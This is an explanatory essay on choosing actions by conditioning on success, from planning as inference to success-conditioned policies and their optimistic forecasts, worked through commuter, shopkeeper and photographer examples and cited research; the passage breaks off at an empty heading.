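# Conditioning on success in one decision and in many: when the method is sound and when it turns optimistic

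## What it means to choose an action by conditioning on success

Conditioning on success is a way of using probability to choose actions. To condition on an event is to keep only the cases in which it occurs and recalculate every probability within them. An agent (a person, animal or program that acts) supposes that it has already reached its goal, works out which action it would then probably have taken, and uses the answer to decide what to do. Computer scientists have built planning programs on this method, psychologists have used it to explain how animals decide, and developers do much the same thing when they train language models on the models' own successful answers.

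Conditioning on success starts from the desired outcome and infers the action. In the usual account of rational choice, the agent instead starts from its options, estimates how well each would turn out, and takes the best. In simple cases the two procedures choose the same action.

### The terms in one example

Take a commuter who has to be at her desk by nine. At her front door she either gets on her bicycle or takes the train. The bicycle brings her straight to the office, barring punctures and headwinds. The train reaches the main station punctually or late, and from there she either walks or waits for a tram. The walk always takes the same time, while the tram is quick once it comes. Suppose that her log of a hundred mornings looks like this:

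| At the front door | Train | At the station | Mornings | At her desk by nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bicycle | – | – | 40 | 30 |
| train | punctual | walk | 20 | 18 |
| train | punctual | tram | 20 | 9 |
| train | late | walk | 10 | 0 |
| train | late | tram | 10 | 3 |

Each morning is one episode. A *state* is the situation in which she has to act, including everything that affects what can happen next. The states here are the front door, the station after a punctual train, and the station after a late one. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *prior policy* is the one that produced the log. Under it, she takes the train with probability 0.6, and at the station she walks half the time, whether or not the train was late.

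A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in one episode, such as front door, train, late arrival, tram, office. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of each next state after she acts. Her trains were punctual on 40 mornings out of 60, so boarding one leads to a punctual arrival with probability two thirds. Dynamics are *deterministic* if each action can lead to only one next state.

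We can score a morning in two ways. The *return* is the total reward collected in an episode. If she counts ten points for being on time and subtracts three for the train fare, the return is 10 for a successful bicycle ride, 7 for a successful train journey, and −3 for a failed train journey. The *success event* is the yes-or-no outcome we condition on, here being at her desk by nine, which happened on 60 of the 100 mornings.

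Bayes' rule gives the probability of an action once one knows that the success event occurred:

P(action | success) = P(action) × P(success | action) / P(success)

The vertical bar means "given". P(action) is the prior probability of the action, before we know whether the morning succeeded, and the left-hand side is the posterior probability, after we learn that it did. She took the train on 60 per cent of mornings, half of her train journeys succeeded, and 60 per cent of all mornings succeeded, so the posterior probability of the train is 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.5. For the bicycle it is 0.4 × 0.75 / 0.6 = 0.5. Counting gives the same answer, since 30 of the 60 successful mornings began with the train and 30 with the bicycle. Learning that she was on time therefore lowers the probability that she took the train from 60 to 50 per cent.

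### Planning as inference

Engineers mostly use Bayes' rule to estimate something hidden from something measured, such as the words in a speech recording. Toussaint (2009), in *Probabilistic inference as a model of planned behavior*, describes how the same calculation can be used to choose actions. The agent knows where it is. It treats the state it wants to reach as though it had already observed it, which Toussaint calls a "mental observation" of a future event, and infers the step that fits both. For example, somebody who walks past an advertisement for ice cream pictures herself eating some, then infers the steps that would lead to that.

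Researchers now call this planning as inference, or control as inference. *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* (2025) summarizes it as building a probabilistic model of actions or trajectories, conditioning it on the goal, and deriving the policy from the posterior. An agent facing several steps repeats the conditioning at each one, using the same goal and the current state.

The idea grew out of a wish to reuse software. In the 1980s researchers had good algorithms for belief networks, which are graphs of chance variables and the probabilities that link them. Decision problems came in a richer format, the influence diagram, which has separate symbols for chance events, decisions and the value of the outcome. Cooper (1988), in *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams*, translated influence diagrams into belief networks. He turned each decision into a chance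 variable with an arbitrary prior probability for every alternative, and the value into a true-or-false variable. The probability that this variable is true rises linearly with the value of the outcome, from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best.

Cooper's example has a hidden condition, which can be read as a disease, with a prior probability of 0.4. A positive finding raises that probability to 0.62. One action is worth 4 if the condition is present and −1 if it is absent; the other is worth −3 if it is present and 7 if it is absent. After rescaling, the first action has a success probability of 0.51 and the second about 0.38, so the first is better. Converting 0.51 back to the original scale gives the first action's expected value, 2.1. "Success" here is a way to encode the size of a value as a probability, and it need not correspond to any real event.

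Cooper still tried each alternative in turn and compared the success probabilities. *Decision Making Using Probabilistic Inference Methods* (Shachter and Peot, 1992) describes how to work backwards from success to action. They give every alternative the same prior probability, set the success variable to 1 as if it had been observed, and ask which alternative is now the most probable. By Bayes' rule, when all the priors are equal, the posterior probability of an alternative is proportional to its expected utility, so the most probable alternative is also the best. With unequal priors, this can fail. The commuter's bicycle succeeds three times in four and her train only half the time, but the two have equal posterior probabilities if the prior reflects her habit of taking the train.

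Shachter and Peot handled several decisions in a row by working backwards. They solved the last decision, wrote its best choice into the model, and only then inferred the one before it. Later work did not always take this precaution. In *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, Attias (2003) treated all the actions as hidden variables with their own priors and computed their posterior, given that the agent reaches the goal within a set number of steps. Toussaint found the paper inspiring but pointed out that it does not exactly solve the standard problem of finding the policy with the highest expected return. The best action now depends on what the agent will do later, so the model must already contain good later choices. Toussaint's remedy is to alternate repeatedly between inference and improving the policy.

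Solway and Botvinick (2012), in *Goal-Directed Decision Making as Probabilistic Inference*, brought the idea into psychology and neuroscience. In their theory, the brain assumes reward and infers the policy that best explains it. They use a rat in a maze with two successive turns to show how later choices cause trouble. The best route is to turn left twice, but if the rat is equally likely to go either way at the second junction, turning right first is better. A procedure that infers each turn separately will therefore go wrong. Solway and Botvinick instead repeat the inference, assuming the reward each time and using the last posterior as the new prior, and they prove that this leads to the optimal policy. It is less certain whether brains do something similar. The simulations in the paper fit known patterns in animal behaviour, but other mechanisms might also produce those patterns, and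 Toussaint calls the link to neural function tentative.

They also explain why the reward has to be turned into a yes-or-no event. Conditioning directly on the largest possible reward fails whenever the agent cannot reach the state that offers it, or cannot reach it with certainty, as is usually the case.

### Three uses of the posterior

Conditioning on success gives a posterior distribution over whole trajectories. This distribution provides at least the probability of the next action, a forecast of how the episode will go, and a plan to follow. The commuter's log is small enough that one can read all three directly from it.

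To choose her next action, she considers only her current state and finds the probability of each action given success. The rule that does this in every state is the *success-conditioned policy*. At the front door, it assigns probability one half to the train and one half to the bicycle. At the station after a punctual train, it assigns two thirds to walking, because 18 of the 27 successful mornings that passed through that state continued on foot. After a late train, it always chooses the tram, since no walk from there succeeded. After each action, she sees what has happened and applies the policy again.

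A forecast covers everything in the trajectory, including the parts the commuter does not control. Among the 60 successful mornings, 30 were bicycle rides, 18 a punctual train and a walk, 9 a punctual train and a tram, and 3 a late train and a tram. These proportions are right for a colleague who sees her at her desk at nine and wonders how she got there, but they mislead the commuter as she boards. The train was punctual on 27 of the 30 successful train mornings, or 90 per cent, whereas her trains are punctual only 67 per cent of the time overall. In the tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) traces the discrepancy to the posterior itself, in which both the dynamics and the actions depend on success. An agent that mistakes these dynamics for the real ones behaves as if it had some control over chance.

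The forecast can also begin with a different action from the one with the highest next-action probability. Train and bicycle are equally probable at the front door, but the most probable successful trajectory is the bicycle ride, with half of the total. The other half is split among three paths that begin with the train, and the most probable of these has only 30 per cent.

A plan is a sequence of actions settled in advance. "Take the train, then walk" is the most common successful way of using the train, but it works only when the train is punctual. If she follows it whatever happens, she will be on time on 60 per cent of mornings. If she instead checks the clock on arrival and takes the tram after a late train, her chance of being on time is 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3, or 70 per cent. The gain comes entirely from being able to react, which a fixed sequence doesn't allow.

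Much of the disagreement about conditioning on success comes from confusing these uses. Critics who say the method relies on good luck are right about the forecast and about any plan copied from it. Their criticism does not apply to the probability of taking the train in the log, which depends on the success rate of all 60 train journeys, including the late ones. Counting the late trains there does not make the forecast or the copied plan less optimistic.

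*What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers had also used "planning as inference" for several different calculations. Some compute the posterior probability of each variable separately. Others find the single most probable trajectory, or the fixed sequence of actions that does best on average over chance events. The paper defines planning itself as finding the best policy, which can respond to each new state. These calculations can give different results when outcomes depend on chance. With deterministic dynamics, the most probable trajectory, the best fixed sequence and the best policy all achieve the same value, because nothing unexpected can happen. Computing posterior probabilities separately can still give a wrong estimate of how good the situation is, though it leads to optimal choices if the goal is simply to succeed or fail.

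Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues tested how far apart the methods are by generating 5,000 small decision problems with an all-or-nothing reward at the end and varying the amount of randomness in them. When there was little randomness, the most probable trajectory and the best fixed sequence, both computed exactly, beat the team's own planning algorithm, which is only approximate. When there was a lot, the planning algorithm beat every alternative. Because it won despite being approximate, this is fairly strong evidence that the type of inference matters. In another test, the agent could give up some reward to make quick reactions less necessary. A leading fixed-sequence method did this and earned 0.33, while the planning algorithm left its surroundings unchanged, reacted, and earned 1.

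They also ran their algorithms on six sets of problems from an international planning competition. Four of the six involved almost no randomness, and on those the planning algorithm did about as well as the best older methods. It did clearly better on the other two. If standard test problems are often like this, researchers could easily mix up the different calculations for years without much effect on their results.

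When a single choice leads straight to success or failure, the next action is the whole plan, so the forecast has no later step to get wrong. The train journey has more steps, because the arrival may be on time or late and is followed by a second choice, between the front door and the desk. What changes when chance events and further choices come between an action and its outcome?

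## A single choice between two options

A shopkeeper on an island has to get a parcel to the mainland by evening. The ferry delivers on time on 80 per cent of days, whatever the weather. Her neighbour's small boat always gets through when the sea is calm and never when it is rough. The sea is calm on two days in five, so the boat succeeds 40 per cent of the time. She must hand the parcel over at dawn, before she can tell what the sea will do, and after that she has nothing left to decide. So far she has tossed a coin each morning. Suppose that her record of a hundred days looks like this:

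| Sent by | Sea | Days | On time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ferry | calm | 20 | 16 |
| ferry | rough | 30 | 24 |
| boat | calm | 20 | 20 |
| boat | rough | 30 | 0 |

Of the 60 parcels that arrived on time, 40 went by ferry and 20 by boat. Conditioning on success therefore raises the ferry's probability from 1/2 to 2/3 and lowers the boat's to 1/3.

The same counting works for any number of options. Let π(a) be the prior probability of action a, and let q(a) be its *success weight*, which is the probability of success after the action when all later actions follow the prior policy. Here there are no later actions, so the success weight is simply the option's chance of success. The average success rate, v, is the sum of π(a) × q(a) over all the actions. In these symbols, Bayes' rule gives the success-conditioned policy:

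π₊(a) = π(a) × q(a) / v

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, also writes this as

π₊(a) = π(a) × (1 + (q(a) − v) / v)

In this form, each action's probability rises or falls by the same percentage that its success weight is above or below the average. The average here is 60 per cent. The ferry's 80 per cent is a third higher, so its probability rises by a third, and the boat's 40 per cent is a third lower, so its probability falls by a third.

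### What one step gains

If the shopkeeper now sends two parcels in three by ferry and one in three by boat, her success rate is 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4, or 0.667, up from 0.60. To see why the rate always moves in this direction, multiply each new probability by its success weight and add up. The new rate is the average of q(a)² under the prior policy, divided by v. The average of a squared quantity equals its squared average plus its variance, so

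new rate = (v² + variance) / v = v × (1 + variance / v²)

The last fraction is the *action-influence*, the variance of the success weights across the prior policy's actions divided by their squared mean. For the shopkeeper, the two weights lie 0.2 above and 0.2 below the mean of 0.60, so the variance is 0.04, the squared mean is 0.36 and the action-influence is 1/9. The new success rate is 0.60 × (1 + 1/9), again 0.667. A variance is never negative, so the success rate cannot fall. It stays the same only if every action the prior policy uses has the same success weight, as when that policy always takes the same action. Russo proves a related guarantee for episodes with many decisions.

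He also shows that the action-influence measures how far the policy has moved. It is the sum, over all actions, of the squared change in each action's probability divided by its prior probability. The probabilities of the ferry and the boat each changed by 1/6 from a prior of 1/2, so each contributes 1/18, and the sum is 1/9. Anyone who has the old and new policies can therefore work out the relative gain in a single decision without sending another parcel.

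The guarantee holds even when habit keeps the better option from becoming the most probable, as it did for the commuter. If the shopkeeper had used the ferry on only one day in five, conditioning on success would raise the ferry's probability only to 1/3, but her success rate would still rise from 0.48 to 0.533.

### Sampling in proportion to success

Anyone who knows the two success rates should use the ferry every day and succeed 80 per cent of the time. The success-conditioned policy chooses each action in proportion to its share of past successes, so it takes the boat a third of the time and closes only a third of the gap between 60 and 80 per cent. Shachter and Peot avoided this loss by taking the most probable action, which adds a maximization step to conditioning.

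One can also repeat the conditioning, using each posterior as the next prior, as Solway and Botvinick did. Every repetition multiplies the odds of the ferry against the boat by 0.8 / 0.4, or 2. They start at 1 to 1 and go to 2 to 1, 4 to 1 and 8 to 1, which makes the ferry's probability 0.667, 0.80 and 0.889. The success rate climbs to 0.667, 0.72 and 0.756. In general, as Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, prove for a single decision, the probability of an action after k steps is proportional to

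π(a) × q(a)ᵏ

Suppose the shopkeeper tossed her coin once, sent k parcels on k separate days by whichever method came up, and all of them arrived. The formula also gives the probability that she used the ferry in this case, which is the same as after k rounds of conditioning. A long run of successes is much stronger evidence for the more reliable method than a single success.

Conditioning on success can improve a policy very little, as an example of Russo's with two arms shows. (Options are called arms in gambling problems modelled on slot machines.) One arm succeeds with probability 0.495 and the other with probability 0.505, and the prior policy pulls each half the time. The conditioned policy pulls them with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, which raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005. Always pulling the better arm would give 0.505, so one step closes 1 per cent of the gap. With two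 equally likely options, this share is always the square root of the action-influence, which is 0.0001 here.

The steps are small because the arms have nearly the same success rate, and what counts is the ratio of the rates. Two arms that succeed with probabilities 0.015 and 0.005 also differ by 0.01, but the better one is three times as good, and one step closes half the gap. The formula for k steps gives these probabilities for the better option in each example:

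| Rounds of conditioning | Ferry (0.8 against 0.4) | Better arm (0.505 against 0.495) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.505 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.510 |
| 3 | 0.889 | 0.515 |
| 7 | 0.992 | 0.535 |
| 110 | 1.000 | 0.900 |
| 230 | 1.000 | 0.990 |

Brun and Sun (2026) generalize this pattern in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*. They show that in a single decision, the number of rounds needed to get within ε of the best success rate grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. For the shopkeeper, their bound guarantees a rate within 0.01 of the ferry's 0.8 after seven rounds, and she gets there in six. The bound grows without limit as the second-best option's success rate approaches the best option's, so they add another that depends only on ε and the best option's prior probability.

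They also point out that somebody who knows the success rates can pick the best option in one step, so repeated conditioning is a slow way to solve this kind of problem. In its favour, they mention that the policy never changes abruptly and that every option in use stays in use. The latter matters when the agent has to estimate the success rates as it goes, since it keeps collecting evidence about all of them. Russo likewise describes the method as cautious, because when it fails, the policy hardly changes, and this is easy to see.

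### The belief about the sea

The posterior also includes a belief about whether the sea is calm, which decides whether the boat gets through. The sea is calm on 40 per cent of all days, but 36 of the 60 parcels that arrived, or 60 per cent, travelled on calm days. Among successful boat trips, the figure is 100 per cent. Conditioning on success can therefore make the belief about chance too optimistic even when there is only one decision.

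If the shopkeeper used it to compare her options again, she would wrongly choose the boat, because on a sea that is certain to be calm the boat is sure to arrive and the ferry is not. The success-conditioned policy avoids this mistake because it accounts for the boat's 30 failures on rough days, just as the commuter's policy accounted for her late trains, and so weights the boat by the true odds of a calm sea.

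After dawn she has no decision left that could depend on the sea, so she cannot act on the wrong belief. She could still mislead a customer by promising that a parcel on the boat is certain to arrive. A single choice also rules out *predictor-policy incoherence*, in which an agent chooses now as if its later actions will follow the prior policy, although they will be success-conditioned too. *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* describes this problem as arising when the agent conditions on its goal again at every step.

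### When the choice is sound

The guarantee of improvement rests on several conditions, all of which the shopkeeper's example satisfies.

The success event must reflect what the agent wants. Arrival by evening either happens or doesn't, but many outcomes come in degrees. Russo handles these much as Cooper did, by scaling the return to between 0 and 1 and labelling each episode a success with probability equal to its return. This leaves the goal unchanged. Counting only returns above a high threshold as successes changes the goal, and can favour an option that usually does poorly but occasionally does extremely well.

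The choice of scale affects how fast conditioning shifts probability to the better option. Options worth 8 and 4 points out of 10 have success weights of 0.8 and 0.4, and one step from equal priors gives the better option a probability of 0.667. If we add 10 points to every outcome and score out of 20, the weights become 0.9 and 0.7. The same option is still better by 4 points, but one step now raises its probability only to 0.563.

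Every option worth considering also needs a prior probability above zero. If the shopkeeper had never used the ferry, her record would contain no successful ferry trips, and multiplying a prior of zero by any success weight gives zero, however many rounds she repeats. Brun and Sun prove that repeated conditioning converges to the best option among those that the starting policy uses, which may not be the best one available. An option with a tiny prior does rise, but slowly. If the ferry starts at 1 per cent, one step takes it to about 2 per cent, and after seven steps it is the more probable choice.

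She must read only the action probabilities from the posterior, and leave its picture of the sea alone, for the reasons already given.

Finally, the past choices must not have depended on information that the record leaves out. The shopkeeper tossed a coin, so her choices did not depend on the sea. *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robots that handle objects, proves a one-step result that makes this condition precise. If no unrecorded information influenced the past actions, and every action in question has some prior probability, then the frequency with which an outcome followed an action equals the probability of that outcome when somebody deliberately takes the action. This holds even if part of the world is hidden, as the state of the sea is at dawn, but the frequency and the probability can differ when hidden information affects both the choice and the outcome.

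### Seeing an action and taking it

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with an example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and opens that box, so someone who sees the expert open the first box can infer that the prize is in it. Suppose an agent learns from records of the expert without being told where the prize was. The expert opens each box half the time in the records, so the agent picks one at random. If it then treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, it will conclude that the prize is in whichever box it picked.

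Statisticians distinguish the two situations by writing do(a) for an action that the agent sets itself. Here P(prize | a) is 1, because an expert's choice reveals where the prize is, and P(prize | do(a)) is 1/2, because a random choice reveals nothing. Seeing an expert's action changes the probability of each hidden state according to how likely the expert was to act that way in it, but taking an action doesn't change those probabilities, so the agent can learn only from what happens next. Ortega and colleagues use the term *delusion* for the mistake of treating one's own action as evidence about the hidden state. They add that conditioning on a goal has the same weakness, because the agent chooses the goal and then draws conclusions from it about a hidden state that its choice could not have affected.

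Douglas and colleagues apply the idea to a stock trader. The trader can tell, perhaps from intuition or private data, whether a share is about to rise or fall, and so buys before every rise and sells before every fall. A predictive model learns from records that contain the trades and the profits but not the trader's knowledge. If rises and falls are equally common, the model will correctly predict that the trader buys half the time, sells half the time, and always makes a profit. When the model chooses the trades, it buys and sells at random and makes a profit half the time, but it still predicts a profit after every trade.

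In this example the false success weights leave the policy unchanged. Buying and selling both appear to succeed every time, so the action-influence is zero, and conditioning on profit leaves the probability of each at one half. A trader who knows nothing about the share cannot do better than that. However, the estimated success rate is wrong, at 100 per cent when it should be 50.

The choice itself can also get worse. Suppose the shopkeeper takes over the records of a retired sailor who could read the sea at dawn. He used the boat on the 40 calm days in every hundred, and every parcel arrived. He used the ferry on the 60 rough days, and 48 parcels arrived, a success rate of 80 per cent. Conditioning on success raises the probability of choosing the boat from 0.40 to 40/88, about 0.45. But the shopkeeper cannot read the sea, and for her the boat still succeeds only 40 per cent of the time.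 She would succeed on 64 per cent of days if she copied how often the sailor used each method, but on about 62 per cent with the success-conditioned policy. Repeating the calculation with the sailor's success rates would eventually put every parcel on the boat, and her success rate would fall to 40 per cent.

The algebra that ruled out a fall is still correct for these records, but it doesn't describe her success rate, because her choices aren't related to the sea in the same way as the sailor's were.

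When an agent makes the same choice many times, the mistake can reinforce itself. Ortega and colleagues give an example with five arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60 per cent of the time and each other arm 10 per cent of the time. An agent that does not know the best arm imitates the expert for 20 rounds, updating its beliefs after each round. One version of the agent treats its past pulls as if the expert had made them, while the other treats them as its own and learns only from the payouts.

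The first version gets stuck because it counts its own pulls as expert evidence. The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one, so seeing the expert pull it multiplies the odds that it is the best by 6. Receiving no payout is a third as likely from the best arm as from another, which divides the odds by 3. So when the agent pulls an arm at random and gets nothing, it doubles the odds that the arm is the best. In two of the three printed runs, this agent settled on a wrong arm. In all three runs of the other version, the agent was mostly pulling the best arm by the end. Six short runs are little evidence of how often such an agent fails, but the arithmetic accounts for the pattern.

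Ortega and colleagues also state that treating an action as evidence does no harm when no hidden variable links the actions to the outcomes. If the agent can observe nearly everything the expert knew, the harm will be small. A shopkeeper with the sailor's records and a reliable weather forecast would run little risk, as long as she treated calm and rough mornings as separate states.

### Learning from one's own attempts

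*WhatIf* lists ways to deal with hidden information, including choosing some actions at random and recording whatever the past decision-maker knew. Douglas and colleagues study another, which is to let the agent act, record the results, and train it again on them. They explain that an action's success rate in an expert's records is an average over the hidden states in which the expert chose it. In the agent's own records, the average covers the hidden states as they naturally occur, because the agent could not see them when it chose. In the boat example, the sailor's records contain only calm days and give a success rate of 1. The shopkeeper's own trips give 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0, or 0.4, which is the figure she needs, and she gets it without having to find out how the sailor read the sea.

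Douglas and colleagues tested the remedy on a simulated padlock with 15 switches, each either up or down. The switches start in random positions, the player flips one per turn, and the lock opens when they match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code were the same in every game, and the last five were random. The expert players knew the whole code and needed at most 15 moves. The researchers trained a small transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, on the starting positions, the experts' moves and a marker showing when the lock opened. The model could learn the ten fixed digits from these games, but not the last five digits of a new game's code.

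An expert flips one of the last five switches only if it is in the wrong position. A model trained on experts will therefore treat any such flip, including its own, as a sign that the switch is now right. The paper's appendix illustrates this with a smaller lock that has three unknown switches. After flipping all three, one after another, the model predicts with nearly 100 per cent confidence that the lock will open, although the lock has been in only four of the eight possible combinations.

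The researchers then let the model play, relabelled as failures the games in which it had not found the code, and fine-tuned it, or continued its training, on the new data. They measured delusion as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probability of seeing the lock open and the true probability. The divergence is zero when the two agree. For example, being certain of an event gives a score of 1.386 if its true chance is one in four and 0.177 if its true chance is about 84 per cent.

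| Training | Delusion measure | Games solved |
|---|---|---|
| expert games only | 1.386 | 16.28% |
| expert games, then its own games | 0.177 | 17.05% |
| random games only | not reported | 0.049% |

The delusion measure fell to about an eighth of its earlier value, as the theory predicts. The share of games solved rose by less than one percentage point, and the paper gives no margin of error, so there is little evidence that the model played better. The paper does give a reason to expect improvement, since conditioning on success should favour games that try more combinations once the model has seen its own failures.

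Learning from experts first still helped. A model trained only on random moves solved almost nothing, even with 4,000 rounds of training, the same total as 2,000 on expert games and 2,000 on fine-tuning. The model that started with expert games learned the ten fixed digits from them, and fine-tuning on its own games then corrected most of its false confidence about the other five.

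## A two-stage decision with a chance event and a later choice

A wildlife photographer wants a picture of an ibex, a wild mountain goat, before dark. Each morning she chooses between two plans. The *safe* plan is to wait in a hut near the village, where an ibex comes past on one day in four. The *risky* plan is to drive up to a mountain pass. Rockfall blocks the road on seven days in ten, and she finds out only when she gets there, too late to do anything else. On the other three days the road is clear and she drives on to a fork. Ibex always graze along the upper track and never along the lower one. Until now she has tossed a coin in the morning and, whenever she got that far, another at the fork. Suppose that her record of 400 days looks like this:

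| Plan | Road | At the fork | Days | Days with a picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | – | – | 200 | 50 |
| risky | clear | upper track | 30 | 30 |
| risky | clear | lower track | 30 | 0 |
| risky | blocked | – | 140 | 0 |

Unlike the shopkeeper, who had nothing left to decide once her parcel had gone, the photographer still has to choose a track after chance has determined the state of the road.

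The safe plan worked on 50 days out of 200, so its success weight is 0.25. The risky plan worked on 30 out of 200, so its weight is 0.15, which is the 0.3 chance of a clear road times the 0.5 chance that the coin sends her up the right track. She used the safe plan on 50 of the 80 days when she got her picture, so conditioning on success raises the probability of the safe plan from 0.5 to 0.625 and lowers that of the risky plan to 0.375.

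Her beliefs about the rest of a risky day change much more. On all 30 successful risky days, the road was clear and she took the upper track. Conditioning on the risky plan and success therefore raises the probability of a clear road from 0.3 to 1, and the probability that she takes the upper track at the fork from 0.5 to 1. Like the commuter's forecast of punctual trains, these beliefs are right about past successes but would mislead her when she sets out.

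### Three values for the risky plan

If she keeps conditioning on success, she asks again at the fork which action goes with success. All 30 pictures from beyond the rockfall came from the upper track, so the success-conditioned policy takes that track every time. The road is still clear on only three days in ten, so the risky plan succeeds with probability 0.3 × 1, or 0.30. This is higher than the success weight of 0.15 but lower than the probability of 1 that one would infer from the successful trajectories alone, since in every one of them the road was clear and she chose well.

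The values differ only in the probabilities that go into them for the road and for the fork:

| | Coin toss at the fork | Upper track every time |
|---|---|---|
| Road clear on 30% of days | 0.15 (success weight) | 0.30 (true value) |
| Road always clear | 0.50 | 1 (forecast) |

The forecast is too high because it uses the wrong probability for the road, and the success weight is too low because it uses the wrong probability for the fork. Only the success weight affects which plan she picks. It gives the risky plan 0.15, below the safe plan's 0.25, but the risky plan's true value is 0.30, so conditioning on success makes her more likely to choose the worse plan.

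This is predictor-policy incoherence. In the morning she chooses as though a coin will decide at the fork. Douglas and colleagues describe such agents as choosing as though somebody less competent will make their later moves. The success weight is accurate when the later choices do follow the prior. If the photographer lends her car to an assistant who tosses a coin at every fork, 0.15 is the right figure and the assistant should stay in the hut. If she drives and expects to take the upper track with probability r, the risky plan succeeds with probability 0.3 × r, which beats the 0.25 from staying in the hut only when r is above 5/6.

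If she used the forecast, she would choose the pass, which is the better plan, but she would be right only by coincidence. If the road were clear on only one day in a hundred, every successful risky day would still have had a clear road, so the forecast would still be 1, but the plan would succeed only 1 per cent of the time. In general, if the road is clear with probability p, the risky plan has a true value of p and a success weight of p/2. The risky plan is better than the safe one when p is above 0.25, but it has the higher success weight only when p is above 0.5, so choosing by success weight makes her too cautious when p is between 0.25 and 0.5. She would never wrongly choose the risky plan by using the success weight, but she would by using the forecast whenever p is below 0.25.

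Even this comparison assumes that she leaves the safe plan at 0.25. An ibex came past the hut on every successful safe day, so if she conditions both plans on success, each gets a forecast of 1 and she cannot use the forecasts to rank them.

### Splitting the posterior into choices and chance

Two general formulas lie behind these numbers. Let v(s) be the probability of success from state s, and let q(s, a) be the success weight of action a in that state. In both, all later actions follow the prior policy. The success-conditioned policy has the same form as for a single choice, with a separate calculation for each state:

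π₊(a | s) = π(a | s) × q(s, a) / v(s)

Bayes' rule does the same to chance. Let P(s′ | s, a) be the true probability that action a in state s leads to the next state s′. Among successful trajectories, this probability becomes

P₊(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) × v(s′) / q(s, a)

These are the *posterior dynamics*. Each transition probability is multiplied by the probability of success from the next state and divided by the probability of success from the current state and action. The numerator needs only v(s′) because, once the agent is in s′, how it got there doesn't affect its probability of success. *Doob's Lagrangian* (2024), a paper on random motion that has to end in a given region, gives a version of the formula without actions and notes that it is Bayes' rule with the ordinary transition probability as the prior.

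Once the photographer has chosen the risky plan, she succeeds with probability 0.5 if the road is clear and 0 if it is blocked. The road is clear with probability 0.3, so her overall probability of success is 0.15. Given success, the probability that the road was clear is therefore 0.3 × 0.5 / 0.15 = 1, and the probability that it was blocked is 0.7 × 0 / 0.15 = 0.

Along a whole trajectory, most of these factors cancel. Take a day with the risky plan, a clear road and the upper track. The morning's choice contributes a factor of 0.15 / 0.20, the road contributes 0.5 / 0.15, and the choice at the fork contributes 1 / 0.5. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves 1 / 0.20, or 5. Such days make up 7.5 per cent of her record and five times as much, 37.5 per cent, of her successful days. Every successful trajectory gets this same factor, 1 / P(success), and every failed one gets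 zero, just as conditioning requires. The posterior over trajectories is therefore a product of conditioned actions and posterior dynamics:

P(trajectory | success) = product over all steps of π₊(a | s) × P₊(s′ | s, a)

Levine writes the posterior in this form, with one more factor for the starting state, since luck can also affect where an episode begins.

Coghi and Garrahan (2025), in *Self-interacting processes via Doob conditioning*, work through the same cancellation for chains of random states with no agent in them. At each step they multiply the transition probability by the chance of success just after the step and divide by the chance just before it. Their rule covers both formulas above if we count "has chosen the risky plan, has not yet seen the road" as a separate state. The same calculation then applies to the photographer's choice of track and the condition of the road, with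 no distinction between her decision and a chance event.

Physicists don't need such a mark, because they use the method to study rare events in simulations. One of Coghi and Garrahan's examples is a random walk that moves up or down with each toss of a fair coin and has to end where it began. One can change the probabilities so that every run ends there, instead of running the ordinary walk many times and discarding every run that ends elsewhere, which they call highly inefficient. In a four-step walk that starts by going up, for instance, the probability of going up again falls from 1/2 to 1/3. *A reinforcement learning approach to rare trajectory sampling* (2020) shows that step-by-step probabilities of this kind always exist and reproduce the conditioned trajectories exactly.

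Somebody who runs a simulation sets all of its probabilities and can load the dice as the formula requires. The photographer can change how she picks plans and tracks, but she has no say in how often rocks fall on the road. When she follows the success-conditioned policy, her days come from π₊ and the true dynamics P. The difference from the forecast is large:

| Trajectory | Under the prior policy | Forecast, given success | Under the conditioned policy |
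|---|---|---|---|
| safe, picture | 12.5% | 62.5% | 15.6% |
| safe, no picture | 37.5% | 0% | 46.9% |
| risky, clear, upper track | 7.5% | 37.5% | 11.3% |
| risky, clear, lower track | 7.5% | 0% | 0% |
| risky, blocked | 35.0% | 0% | 26.3% |

Russo warns against confusing the states in successful trajectories with the states that the new policy will reach. Successful trajectories select for lucky draws as well as good actions, he explains, and a policy that imitates the actions "cannot re-create the luck". The photographer passed through the fork on 37.5 per cent of her successful days, but under the conditioned policy she will reach it on only about 11 per cent of all days. If a program learns only from the successful days, the fork therefore appears in its data more than three times as often as the program will later meet it. Russo uses the largest such ratio to bound how far the success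 rate can shift if the program copies the conditioned policy imperfectly.

With deterministic dynamics, the forecast and the experience agree because q(s, a) equals v(s′), so the multiplier is 1 and conditioning leaves the dynamics unchanged. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues get the same result by treating inference as an optimization problem in which a belief that gives any weight to an impossible transition scores minus infinity, so only the true dynamics can be optimal.

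*Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* likewise proves that when the dynamics are deterministic, an agent that follows the conditioned policy reproduces the posterior over trajectories exactly. In the paper's main example, a mountain race, a runner who takes the ridge path comes to a fork, where one branch leads to the finish and the other to a chasm. If the runner chooses a branch by coin flip, the ridge has a success weight of 1/2, below the 3/4 of an easier path through the forest. But the outcome on the ridge depends only on which branch the runner chooses, so a runner who conditions again at the fork is certain to finish. The forecast of 1 is correct there, and only the success weight is wrong.

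### When a blocked road is not hopeless

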